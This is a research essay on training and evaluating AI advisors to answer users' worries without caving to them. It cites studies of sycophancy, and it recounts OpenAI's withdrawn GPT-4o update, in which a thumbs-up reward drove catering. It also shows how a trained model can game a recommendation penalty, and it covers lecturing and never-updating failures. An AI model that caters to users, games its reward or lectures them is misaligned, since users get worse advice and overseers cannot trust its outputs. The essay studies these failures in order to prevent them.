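The advisor couldn't check that the man worked for the retailer, but it was right to believe him, since people rarely claim to work somewhere they don't. It would be wrong to give the same weight to his opinion that the market is about to crash, because many people predict crashes in good years and bad. As with headlines, the weight should depend on the likelihood ratio.

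Suppose the advisor thinks there is a 2% chance that the investor's fund has just raised its fees, and the investor tells it that the fund has. If 90% of people whose fund had raised its fees would say so, and 1% of the others would say so by mistake, her statement raises the chance to 65%. The advisor should ask to see the letter, even though its own information shows no change in the fee.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested how well models make such distinctions. They took exam questions that two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) could answer correctly, and added a sentence supporting a plausible wrong answer. They varied who the sentence was attributed to.

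The models often switched to a wrong answer when the user believed it, but they switched far more often when the answer came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a textbook. They were also more likely to follow a source described in the prompt as right 90% of the time than one described as right 20% of the time. When the user and a credible source gave different wrong answers, models that switched mostly chose the source's answer.

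If models agreed with users mainly to please them, they should agree less when the user can't see the answer. Shapira and colleagues told the models that only a private grader would see some of their answers, and checked that the models understood this, but it made little difference to how much they agreed. The models seem to have treated the user's opinion as information and given it too much weight. So the investor's headline might influence an advisor more if she presents it as a report from a respected newspaper than as her own opinion, even if it predicts nothing in either case.

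The researchers then measured how often models changed their answers when half the suggestions were right and half were wrong. Opus 5 followed the user much less often than Sonnet 5 did (21% of the time, compared with 78%), but it also followed credible sources much less often (27%, compared with 98%). Opus may simply have been surer of its first answers. But giving the same model instructions meant to reduce sycophancy also made it follow credible sources less, even though the instructions mentioned only the user.

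The link appears inside models too. In two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, Shapira and colleagues looked for the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, that supported sycophantic answers. They set 1,000 of these to zero, out of billions in each model. The models became less sycophantic and did about as well as before on general tests, but they also became less willing to accept correct answers from reliable sources. When the researchers searched separately for the 1,000 weights behind learning from reliable sources, about a third were also in the sycophancy set. Repeating the sycophancy search with different examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the two abilities use some of the same weights but are not identical.

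A developer who trains an advisor to ignore users' opinions could therefore end up with one that also ignores the letter about fees. This risk may be smaller when training against other kinds of sycophancy, since the researchers found no consistent sign that excessive praise or emotional validation depends on the same weights.

### When the advisor isn't sure

An advisor doesn't need to know exactly how informative a headline is. In the investor's case, selling would be as good as keeping the fund only if such headlines were twice as common before bad years as before good ones. If the advisor is unsure whether that ratio is 1 or 1.5, it can still confidently recommend keeping the fund. If the ratio might be 3, the advisor can't call the headline noise, and it should tell the investor that.

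Discussing a worry is more useful when the advisor is less sure that the worry is noise. Suppose that wrongly dismissing a worry costs the user $1,000 on average, and that explaining its judgment or asking a question would let the advisor catch half of these mistakes, while staying silent would catch almost none. Discussing the worry then saves the user an average of $5 if the advisor is wrong 1% of the time, and $50 if it is wrong 10% of the time.

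Doubt about whether the information is noise is a weaker reason to change the advice. If the advisor's best estimate is a 30% chance of a bad year, keeping the fund is still the better choice, and recommending bonds "to be safe" would give up expected return for no stated reason.

The advisor also has to describe its doubt in a useful way. Models' ratings of their own confidence are not very reliable. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the models rated themselves more confident when the odds appeared as a chance of failure, though the facts were the same. The investor would learn more from hearing what the advisor doesn't know:

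> I don't think this headline should change your plan, but I can't see today's news. Does the article mention your employer, or a fund or company you own? If it does, I'd like to know what it says, because that could change my answer.

A question like this works when the user has time to answer. If the patient writes that he is struggling to breathe, the advisor should tell him to get emergency help before asking anything.

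## How the behaviour could be trained

To train an advisor to answer worries without giving way to them, a developer first has to write down what a good answer is. OpenAI publishes a description of how its models should behave, the Model Spec, and on 29 October 2026 reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, so the Spec is a target rather than a description of ChatGPT's current behaviour.

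### What OpenAI asks of its models

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the values. Honesty means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant professional norms. Under OpenAI's rule against sycophancy, models should approach questions objectively by default. A user can ask for a one-sided view, but the model shouldn't assume she wants one based on what it thinks she would like to hear.

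OpenAI also ranks its rules by how easily a user can change them. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that context alone can change a default such as tone, but only an explicit instruction can change truthfulness or objectivity, which shouldn't "quietly drift based on vibes". The investor's fear can therefore affect how gently the advisor writes but not how much weight it gives her headline. If she asks for the best case for selling, the advisor can write it.

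OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an October 2025 update that added examples of responding to distress or ungrounded beliefs by acknowledging the feelings without reinforcing inaccurate ideas. The examples are in a section on self-harm, delusions and mania, but the principle also suits a patient worried about a rare disease. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

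These principles rule out the worst replies, such as predicting a crash because the investor seems to expect one or recommending a scan because the patient seems to want it. They don't specify how long the explanation should be. OpenAI has retired most of its detailed style guidance and wants style to follow the user's preferences, so an investor who has never stated any could get one line or three paragraphs about her headline.

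It is also unclear how far the advisor can act on its predictions about the investor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that warns against optimising for "immediate approval" and against privately deciding what someone really wants. According to the passage, the model should consider how a user might react to consequences she has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its guess about her eventual decision as a decision she has made. An advisor that expects the investor to sell in the next crash can therefore tell her so and show her Plan B, with a quarter of her savings in bonds, but it can't swap one plan for the other without telling her. The passage doesn't settle which plan the advisor should recommend if she asks.

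The patient might hear the explanation and still ask where he can get a scan. The advisor has reason to tell him, out of respect for his agency, and to follow professional norms by discouraging a test that most doctors would consider unreasonable. It can do both in one reply, but these values don't determine how hard it should try to dissuade him.

### Examples that avoid the hard cases

Examples could settle such questions. OpenAI says it often chooses hard prompts for its examples, near an important boundary between acceptable and unacceptable replies. But Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several considerations favour the same reply, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do when considerations conflict.

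*OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report that compares the two versions of the Model Spec, describes one of the new examples. A user who previously asked the model not to let him order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. The model violates the spec if it orders the cake straight away or flatly refuses. It should ask whether he means this as an exception or would like to wait before deciding.

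The investor could similarly ask her advisor to stop her from selling in a panic. If she then tries to sell during a crash, it is clearly sensible for the advisor to ask whether she means it. The case is harder if she replies that she does, because she has just lost her job and needs the money, but she has eight months of savings. This could be the kind of exception she would have wanted or the panic she warned the advisor about. An example that worked through her case would teach a model more than the dessert example does, because a reasonable person could defend either answer.

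### Forethought's draft

Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) offers draft text that a developer could add to a document like the Spec. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how society should prepare for rapid AI progress. The author spent a couple of days imagining situations in which people might ask an AI for advice, then compared the desired replies with those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The author calls the conclusions very tentative.

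In the draft, the advisor's main job is to "meet the user where they are" and help with the question they asked. But it should also be willing to disagree, because an advisor who only validates what users already think is no help to them. It should state its view directly, give a reason and move on, without lecturing. It can gently point out a bias, as long as it presents the bias as one anyone in the user's position might face. If the user still wants help with something the advisor thinks unwise, it should help, unless that would break its rules against causing harm.

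In one of the draft's scenarios, for example, an executive at an AI company dismisses a safety team's worries and asks how to justify giving the team very little computing power. In the suggested reply, the AI concedes that some of the worries sound like science fiction, disagrees on one point, and then helps with the wording. An advisor following the same pattern would tell the investor that the headline predicts very little, recommend keeping the fund, and sell it if she still wanted to.

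The draft is less clear about users who don't want to hear a correction. Under the draft, the advisor should avoid reframing a question if it expects this to frustrate the user, and should consider how receptive the user is before raising something new. An investor who is certain that a crash is coming will probably be frustrated to hear that her headline is noise, yet she needs to hear it more than someone who is only curious. A model that learned to predict and avoid frustration would fail to correct the users most likely to sell. The draft suggests asking whether the user would be grateful "either now or in hindsight", which helps if the model gives hindsight more weight, but the people rating its replies during training usually react to them immediately.

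### How training on preferences can reward catering

Developers teach models much of their conversational behaviour by asking people which replies they prefer. A typical process has four steps:

1. The developer takes a model that has learned to predict text and trains it further on examples of ideal replies. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's description of this step.
2. The model writes two replies to the same message, and a rater chooses the better one.
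3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give each reply a score that predicts the raters' choices.
4. The developer adjusts the first model so that it writes replies with higher scores.

In step 3, developers often use the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

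Here *r* is a reply's score. Solving for the difference gives r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P)).

Suppose one reply tells the investor to keep her fund and explains why the headline is noise. Another agrees that the market looks dangerous and tells her to sell. If raters prefer the second reply 60% of the time, its score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The developer could subtract a penalty for any change in the recommendation that her headline causes. If selling counts as a change of 1 and keeping the fund as 0, the penalty must exceed 0.41 for the first reply to score higher.

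Without a penalty, the model may cater far more than 60% of the time, because step 4 pushes it towards whichever reply scores higher. Developers usually limit how far this step can move a model from its earlier behaviour. In a common version, if the two replies started out equally likely, the odds of the catering one after full training are e^(d/β), where *d* is its advantage and β is the strength of the limit. With β at 0.1, the results are:

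| Penalty for a full shift | Catering reply's advantage after the penalty | How often the model gives the catering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 98% |
| 0.3 | 0.11 | 74% |
| 0.5 | −0.09 | 28% |
| 0.87 | −0.46 | 1% |

Although only a slight majority of the raters favoured catering to the user, the trained model does so almost every time. A penalty just above 0.41 reverses the model's usual choice but still leaves a lot of catering. Nearly eliminating it takes a penalty about twice as large.

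The penalty is also easy to get around. If the advisor suggests moving only a quarter of the fund, the shift is 0.25, so a penalty of 0.5 for a full shift falls to 0.125. If raters like this reply as much as the advice to sell everything, it still has an advantage of 0.28. An advisor that says to keep the fund because the coming crash will be short receives no penalty, even though its reasons cater to the user.

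The 60% is invented, and raters may not favour catering. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one. But user feedback has pushed an OpenAI model in this direction. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and later withdrew the update because it was too sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI's explanation that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". *SpecEval* (2025) notes that the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky.

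An extra reward can do this by outweighing the main one. Suppose the main reward scores the sound reply 0.3 higher than the catering one, while thumbs ratings score the catering reply 0.41 higher. If the developer takes a weighted average of the two, the catering reply scores higher overall once thumbs ratings have more than about 42% of the weight. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the model's behaviour can look fine until the weight passes that point.

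### What happens when developers train for warmth

Training an advisor to sound warmer is another way to make it better with worried people. This seems safe if warmth is only a matter of style, an assumption that Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*.

Researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and AI models, containing 3,667 pairs of messages, and rewrote each AI reply to sound warmer while keeping its content. They trained GPT-4o and four open models of different sizes on the rewritten replies, then compared them with the original versions of the models on questions with known answers. On average, the warm models were wrong about 7.4 percentage points more often. Errors rose by 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 points on trivia.

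The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions, such as an expression of sadness or a mistaken guess at the answer.

| What the message included | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 6.8 |
| Admiration or deference towards the AI | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| An emotion and a false belief | 12.1 |

The warm models therefore did worst with users who were both upset and mistaken, which is roughly how the advisors see the investor and the patient. Ibrahim and colleagues tested sadness, anger and happiness, but not fear. They found no significant extra effect for anger or happiness, so we can't assume that fear would work like sadness.

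Several checks suggest that warmth itself caused the errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, though the smallest lost 8.6 points on one test, and they refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but this explained little of the difference in errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, the results ranged from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer. Simply instructing these two models to be warm had a weaker and less consistent effect, though it raised errors by up to 14 points when the user stated a false belief.

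This is a problem for OpenAI's plan to adapt ChatGPT's style to users' preferences while keeping its objectivity fixed. Users can already adjust ChatGPT's warmth in a menu. If warmth also changes accuracy, some of them will be choosing worse answers without knowing it. But the experiment used models from 2024, and newer ones may separate style from content better.

It also doesn't show that kindness and accuracy are incompatible. The training conversations came from ordinary use, but a developer could instead build a set of replies that are kind and also correct the user, then check whether a model trained on them makes fewer errors than one trained on warmth alone. An advisor may not need much warmth, since one sentence is enough to acknowledge the investor's worry and the rest of the reply can be as plain as the cold models' answers.

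### Four candidate methods

OpenAI doesn't think any single method can teach everything in its Spec. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI is exploring new ways to teach the five values and will share results later. Four methods seem promising for an advisor dealing with noise, though researchers have tested some much more than others.

| Method | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Paired prompts | A small test on finance questions, with little improvement |
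| Separate rewards for the recommendation and the reply | A proposal |
| Critique against a written rule | Developers already use it for general behaviour; using it for noise is a proposal |
| Rewards based on later outcomes | A proposal |

**Paired prompts.** The developer writes several versions of the same message that differ only in the user's concern.

| What the investor adds to her question | What the model should learn to recommend |
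|---|---|
| Nothing | Keep the fund |
| An alarming headline | Keep the fund, and explain why the headline is weak evidence |
| A headline predicting a boom, and a plan to borrow money to invest | Keep the fund and don't borrow, for the same reason |
| An alarming headline, and a house deposit due in the spring | Move the deposit into cash |

The penalty for recommendation shift should apply to the first three versions, where the right advice about the fund is the same. In the fourth, training should reward the model for changing its advice.

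Zhao and colleagues tried a simpler form of this when they trained a small model to resist misleading profiles, but its accuracy barely improved. A larger model might learn more, and so might one that sees each question both with and without the profile. The pairs would also have to cover many subjects, because a model that has learned to be firm about index funds may still give way on others. In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic reported that Claude was sycophantic in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and described both subjects as exceptions.

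Training could use separate rewards from two graders. One would score only the recommendation, comparing it with what the user's circumstances justify. The other would score whether the reply addresses the user's concern, gives accurate reasons and is easy to follow. The first grader shouldn't see the user's opinions about the market, because they might sway the grader as well as the advisor.

Adding the two scores would be a mistake because a charming reply with the wrong advice could outscore a dull reply with the right advice. Suppose a correct recommendation scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, while the reply is scored from 0 to 1 and given triple weight. The charming reply could score 0 + 3 × 0.9 = 2.7, and the dull one 1 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.2. The developer can avoid this by counting the reply's score only when the recommendation is right. The charming reply then scores 0, and the model can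 still raise its score by explaining sound advice better.

**Critique against a written rule.** The model drafts a reply, compares it with a rule and revises it, and the developer trains the model on the revised version. Ibrahim and colleagues list Constitutional AI, the best-known form of this method, among the common ways of training a model after its initial training. OpenAI uses a related technique, deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to reason about written rules before answering. OpenAI considers it helpful but incomplete. A rule for noise could look like this:

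> Tell the user what her concern changes about the decision and what it doesn't. Change your recommendation only if a fact about her or the world justifies the change, and give that fact as your reason. Ask her a question if a plausible answer would change your advice.

This rule is easier to check than a general instruction to be honest or caring, because a critic can look for the named fact. But the critic may miss an influence that the draft doesn't mention, which was a common problem in Zhao and colleagues' tests. The critic would do better if it also had the recommendation the model made without the user's concern.

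Raters judge a reply within minutes, while the investor cares about the next 20 years. A developer could instead reward advice according to how things turned out, but results are slow and depend heavily on luck. In the original example, keeping the fund gains an average of 3.75 points a year, but single years vary so much that the developer would need about 33 independent years of results to be reasonably confident that the average was above zero. Adding more users barely helps, because everyone who invests in the same year faces the same market.

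The patient's case has a different problem, because the disease is rare. A model that dismissed every tired person's worry about it would be right 49,999 times in 50,000, so training on outcomes would teach it almost nothing about recognising the one person who has it.

Rewarding the model when users stick to their plans would give faster results, but an advisor could earn that reward by promising the investor that prices will recover within a month. It seems better to reward the expected result of the advice, given what the advisor could have known at the time. For financial advice, developers might calculate this using simulated lifetimes like those of Choukhmane and colleagues. The simulation would have to include people who panic, or the model would learn to recommend plans that only very calm people can keep.

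### Failures to expect

A model rewarded for acknowledging worries will probably learn a stock phrase. "I completely understand your concern" fits the investor, the patient and everyone else, so it shows none of them that the advisor considered their case. Repetitive phrasing is a familiar problem, and in March 2026 OpenAI updated one of its models to reduce teasers such as "You'll never believe…". To discourage formulaic sympathy, a grader could move the acknowledgement into a reply to a different worried user, and should give it no reward if it still fits.

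A more dangerous failure is a model that doesn't change its advice when the news is relevant. If 19 out of 20 concerns in the training data are noise, a model that never changes its advice will be right 95% of the time. Making half of the concerns informative would remove this shortcut, but the model might then expect too many of its users' concerns to matter. A flat penalty for changing the recommendation would make the original failure worse. For example, the man who works for the struggling retailer should keep his savings in cash. If 55% of raters prefer the reply that tells him so, its reward advantage is 0.20, and a penalty of 0.5 for any change would make the wrong reply score higher.

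Good examples may not be enough to prevent this, because Shapira and colleagues found that reducing sycophancy can also make models less willing to follow credible sources.

The third failure is lecturing users about bias. Forethought's draft allows the advisor to point out biases gently, and a model rewarded for this could start explaining the psychology of vivid news to every worried investor. OpenAI's Spec warns against such lecturing. 日本時事新聞 reports a new rule that the model must not turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture. In an older OpenAI example, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company, and a reply that begins with the ethics of tobacco breaks the rules.

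The remedy is to reward the advisor more for explaining the evidence than for explaining the user's reaction to it. If the advisor says "Headlines like this appear before good years almost as often as before bad ones", the investor has a claim she can check. If it says "You may be overreacting because the story is vivid", it is guessing why she is worried, and the guess is wrong if her reason is that she needs the money in the spring.

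## How the behaviour could be evaluated

A developer who has trained an advisor to answer worries without giving way to them needs a way to check whether the training worked. Most existing tests measure something else, and some would penalise a good answer to the investor.

### What common tests miss

Accuracy tests usually ask each question on its own, without a worried user. An advisor could recommend keeping the fund in such a test and still recommend selling once the investor describes her headline. *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) shows how wide this gap can be by testing 20 AI models on 600 prewritten conversations in which a patient holds an unsafe medical belief. The models agreed with the belief in 5.9% of replies to the patient's first message and 75.7% of replies to the fifth, in which the patient demanded agreement, so a test that ended after one question would have missed nearly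 all of the agreement.

Satisfaction scores can reward an advisor for catering to its users. At the German bank, clients who brought their own investment ideas took more risk than other clients but were just as satisfied. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports that people tend to like one component of sycophancy, excitement, but not another, obsequiousness. A company that optimised for satisfaction might therefore remove the obsequiousness but keep the excitement.

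Tests for sycophancy come closer, but many don't distinguish catering to users from engaging with them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes three of these tests. The first counts how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, which is a fair measure of giving way. The second counts how often a model agrees with the user's opinion, whether or not agreement is justified. The third, ELEPHANT, checks whether replies validate the user's emotions, avoid direct guidance or accept the user's premise. In *ELEPHANT* (2025), the AI grader's instructions define emotional validation to include acknowledging feelings, with "I'm sorry to hear this" as an example. An advisor that began "That's an unsettling headline to read" would therefore probably lose a mark, even if it then explained why the headline is noise.

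Isley, Gaebler and colleagues tested whether courteous replies get worse sycophancy scores in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026). They took Reddit posts about personal disputes in which the top comment said the poster was in the wrong, and had an AI rewrite each comment to engage more with the poster's point of view. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the rewritten comments scored much higher for sycophancy. In a sample shown to 200 people, participants rated the rewrites of human comments 1.5 points better than the originals on a seven-point scale and thought the poster would be more likely to listen. People who agreed that the poster was in the wrong also preferred the rewrites. For replies originally written by an AI, which were already fairly receptive, the gain was only 0.13 points. Participants were judging replies to someone else, so their ratings don't show that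 anyone would follow the advice.

Researchers also disagree about what sycophancy is. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) cites a survey in which experts consistently recognised unwarranted praise as sycophantic but disagreed about many other behaviours. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) notes that the same wording can be good communication in one context and sycophancy in another. A test of how an advisor handles noise can avoid much of this dispute by measuring how the noise affects the recommendation and scoring the advisor's acknowledgement of it separately.

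### Four versions of each case

The test needs four versions of each case, which combine two kinds of news with two kinds of user.

| | User doesn't voice concern | User voices concern | Right advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| News is noise | "I saw a headline predicting a crash. Should I keep my fund?" | "I saw a headline predicting a crash and I can't stop thinking about it. Should I keep my fund?" | Keep it |
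| News is informative | "My fund is raising its yearly fee from 0.2% to 2%. Should I keep it?" | "My fund is raising its yearly fee from 0.2% to 2% and I can't stop thinking about it. Should I keep it?" | Switch to a similar, cheaper fund |

Everything else in the message stays the same, including the investor's age, her savings, when she needs the money and what she did in past crashes. If every version says she held her fund through the last two crashes, her worry is little evidence that she will panic in the next one.

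The tester then takes four measurements:

- Recommendation shift on noise is how often the advice changes when the user voices concern about a worthless headline. It should be near zero.
- Response to informative news is how often the advice changes as it should when the news is relevant. It should be high whether or not the user is worried.
- The third measurement is how often the reply addresses the concern.
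- The fourth is how often the reply states its verdict plainly.

For the first two, the tester can ask the advisor to end each reply with its recommendation in a fixed form, such as the percentage to keep in the fund, and let a program compare them. The other two need a reader. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) suggests a good check for the third, which is to remove the warm words from the reply and see whether the rest still addresses the person who wrote. For the fourth, the tester could show the reply to someone who hasn't seen the question and ask them what the advisor recommends.

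### 200 cases of noise

AI models can answer the same question differently on different runs, so some changes in advice have nothing to do with the user's concern. Suppose a tester runs 200 noise cases once each, with the user voicing no concern, to get baseline recommendations. When the user voices concern, the recommendation differs from the baseline in 30 cases, or 15%. When the tester reruns the cases without concern, it differs in 10, or 5%. Voicing concern therefore accounts for the additional 10 percentage points.

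If the two sets of runs are independent samples, the standard error of that excess is:

√(0.15 × 0.85 / 200 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 200) ≈ 0.030

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 4 to 16 points. The samples aren't independent, because both come from the same 200 cases. The interval would narrow to about 6 to 14 points if all 10 cases that changed on the rerun were among the 30 that changed with concern, and would stay at about 4 to 16 if none were. In either case, this advisor gives way, provided most of the extra changes go in the direction of the user's worry.

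Showing that an advisor doesn't give way takes many more cases. If the recommendation changed in 5% of cases both with and without the user's concern, the excess would be zero, but with 200 cases the confidence interval would run from about −4 to 4 points. Narrowing it to between −1 and 1 point would take about 3,650 cases.

### Why one measure isn't enough

An advisor can do well on any three of the four measures and still be bad at its job.

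| Advisor | Shift on noise | Response to informative news | Addresses the concern | States its verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores what users care about | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Never changes its recommendation | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Caters to worried users | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Discusses everything and commits to nothing | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

All four would score 75% on average, so a tester should set a minimum for each measure instead of averaging them.

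Real models show similar trade-offs. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how often models dropped a correct answer when a user merely objected, and how often they corrected a wrong answer when given evidence. On one set of fact-checking questions, training Llama-3.1-8B to resist objections made it 33 percentage points less likely to drop a correct answer, but also about 50 points less likely to correct a wrong one. An evaluator who tested only whether the model kept its correct answers would have judged the training a success.

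Pulipaka and colleagues scored sycophancy and acknowledgement separately for eight models, each talking to a simulated user. They found that telling a model to put accuracy first could make it less sycophantic but worse at acknowledging users. With this instruction, Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate fell from 64.4% to 7.4% for sycophancy but rose from 5.5% to 41.8% for acknowledgement. GPT-6-Astra's fell from 27.4% to 3.1% for sycophancy and rose from 0.9% to 15.5% for acknowledgement. A prompt that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth avoided most of the decline in acknowledgement. It reduced Gemini's sycophancy failure rate to 24.9% without making the model colder. But the researchers had tuned that prompt against their own scoring rules, so it may do less well elsewhere.

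None of the eight models ever broke Pulipaka and colleagues' rule about updating on good evidence, which seems to conflict with Ma and colleagues' results. This may be because the models were newer and much larger than the ones Ma and colleagues tested, but the evidence may also have been too obvious. A good test should include news only just strong enough to change the advice, such as a headline with a likelihood ratio of 2.5 in the investor's case, where the threshold is 2.

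Separating the recommendation from the wording seems to help limit deference. Isley and colleagues measured deference by giving a model the same dispute twice, once in the poster's own words and once in the third person. A score of 0.5 means the change made no difference on average, and higher scores mean the model sided more with the poster in the first version. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.47. An instruction to be more receptive raised its score to 0.56, but the score was 0.48 when the model wrote its answer first and then revised only the manner. An advisor could similarly settle on "keep the fund" before considering how to discuss the headline.

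### Comparing the user's opinion with someone else's

A small shift towards the user's view would be reasonable if her opinion carried some information. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) separates this possibility from sycophancy by checking how a model responds when someone else holds the same opinion. It asks for the probability of an outcome in three versions of the prompt: one with no opinion, one with an opinion from a third party identified only by a first name, and one with the same opinion from the user.

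Each shift in probability is measured in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), so a move from 1% to 2% counts for more than a move from 50% to 51%.

| Who believes a bad year is coming | Model's estimate | Log odds | Shift from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody mentioned | 27% | −0.99 | – |
| Emma | 29% | −0.90 | 0.10 |
| The investor | 40% | −0.41 | 0.49 |

The model treats Emma's opinion as weak evidence but gives the investor's opinion far more weight, although the investor knows no more about the market than Emma does. BASIL counts the extra weight, 0.49, as sycophancy.

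A second measure checks whether the model's answer is consistent with its other estimates. Researchers ask the model how likely the outcome is, and how likely the evidence would be if the outcome happened and if it didn't. Bayes' rule then gives the estimate the model should reach. For the headline with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, that is 26.8%, so an estimate of 40% is about 13 points too high. BASIL defines a rational update as one that matches the Bayesian figure. Researchers don't need to know the true answer, so they can use the method for moral questions and forecasts.

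Atwell and colleagues tested six models on predicting how conversations would end, judging whether actions were moral and judging whether they were culturally acceptable. When they asked for a probability directly, the user's opinion moved every model's estimate further than a third party's. The extra shift ranged from 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5, enough to move an estimate from 50% to 52%, to 1.16 for the very small Llama 3.2 1B, enough to move it from 50% to 76%. For GPT-4o mini, the third party's opinion produced 0.32 of the total shift of 0.40. Without the third-party comparison, the whole shift would have looked like an attempt to please the user. This fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that models also defer to sources other than the user.

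When the model's estimate was already too high, the user's opinion usually made it less rational by pushing it further from the Bayesian figure. The same push happened to bring the estimate closer when it was too low. The models were also inconsistent before anyone expressed an opinion, with typical errors of 20 to 45 percentage points.

BASIL tests for consistency, which is a limited standard for an advisor. A model that wrongly believed such headlines appear before 60% of bad years and 20% of good ones could raise its estimate to 50% and tell the investor to sell, and BASIL would not detect the error. BASIL also measures only probabilities, and Zheng's experiment showed that models can estimate well and still choose badly. BASIL is more useful after the four-version test has found a shift, when it can show whether the model defers to this user in particular or to anyone with an opinion.

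### Scoring an explanation by the decision it leads to

So far, these tests say nothing about whether an explanation helps the person who reads it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose scoring an explanation by how much it improves decisions. They define its behavioural value as:

behavioural value = average payoff with the explanation − average payoff without it

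Researchers can measure an explanation's effect by randomly deciding who sees it. Guo and colleagues also use the value of information to calculate the most that any explanation could help a perfect reasoner. If that maximum is low, there is little point in running the experiment.

The ceiling is zero for noise, because the best action is to keep the fund whatever the headline. But an explanation can still help people who would otherwise act on the headline. Suppose 30% of investors would sell after reading it, and an explanation cuts this to 15%. Keeping the fund is worth 3.29 points more than selling, so the explanation is worth about half a point per investor. Guo and colleagues note that results can exceed the ceiling when people do worse than they would by ignoring the information. They consider this a sign of a badly designed experiment, because just telling people the base rate could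 help. But an advisor does face this situation, and a good explanation consists largely of telling the investor the base rate.

Explanations may not always help. Guo and colleagues cite a review of 370 studies, which found that explanations did not significantly improve AI-assisted decisions. They also reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. Much of the benefit may have come from having something extra to look at. An experiment on the investor's headline would need a similar control. Otherwise, researchers might mistake an effect of a reply's length for an effect of its evidence.

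### Who decides what is noise?

The four-version test needs someone to label each piece of news, and there are three obvious ways to do it.

An expert panel is the most natural choice and works well for clear cases. A physician checked the safe answer for all 600 of Joy and Farhan's conversations, which covered only topics with a clear public health consensus. Experts will disagree more about a headline with a likelihood ratio of 1.9. The tester could leave such cases out, but it might be better to keep them and expect the advisor to say the decision is close. The panel shouldn't see whether the user voiced concern, since that might sway its members too.

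Later outcomes are a poor guide to single cases, although they seem more objective. In the investor's example, a quarter of all years are bad, so a quarter of headlines with no predictive value come before a bad year. Testers who labelled headlines by outcome would count all of those as informative. Shapira and colleagues argue that testers should judge an update by the evidence available at the time, because good evidence sometimes points to the wrong answer.

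Constructed cases avoid both problems because the tester chooses the facts that determine the right answer. Choukhmane and colleagues did something similar when they compared AI advice with the optimal choices in their life-cycle model. But constructed cases can be too tidy. Real headlines don't come with a likelihood ratio, so a prompt that supplies one tests arithmetic. It is better to vary ordinary facts, such as whether the user works for the company in the news. *One Size Fits None* (2026) reports that AI investment advice depended mainly on the client's stated risk tolerance and largely ignored the rest of her situation. Some cases should therefore hold the user's stated risk tolerance fixed and vary when she needs the money.

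I would build most of the test from constructed cases and use a panel to check that they are realistic.

### Can an AI grade the replies?

Testers usually use an AI grader when they have thousands of replies to score. Pulipaka and colleagues compared theirs with human raters using a weighted kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On conversations they had held back, kappa between the grader and human raters was 0.63 for sycophancy and 0.66 for acknowledgement. Between pairs of human raters, on a different set, it was about 0.6. The grader is therefore about as reliable as a human rater, though the human raters weren't very reliable. Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues (2026) report in *PatientAgentBench* that a panel of AI graders came within one point of clinicians on a five-point scale 79% to 93% of the time, which is a more forgiving standard.

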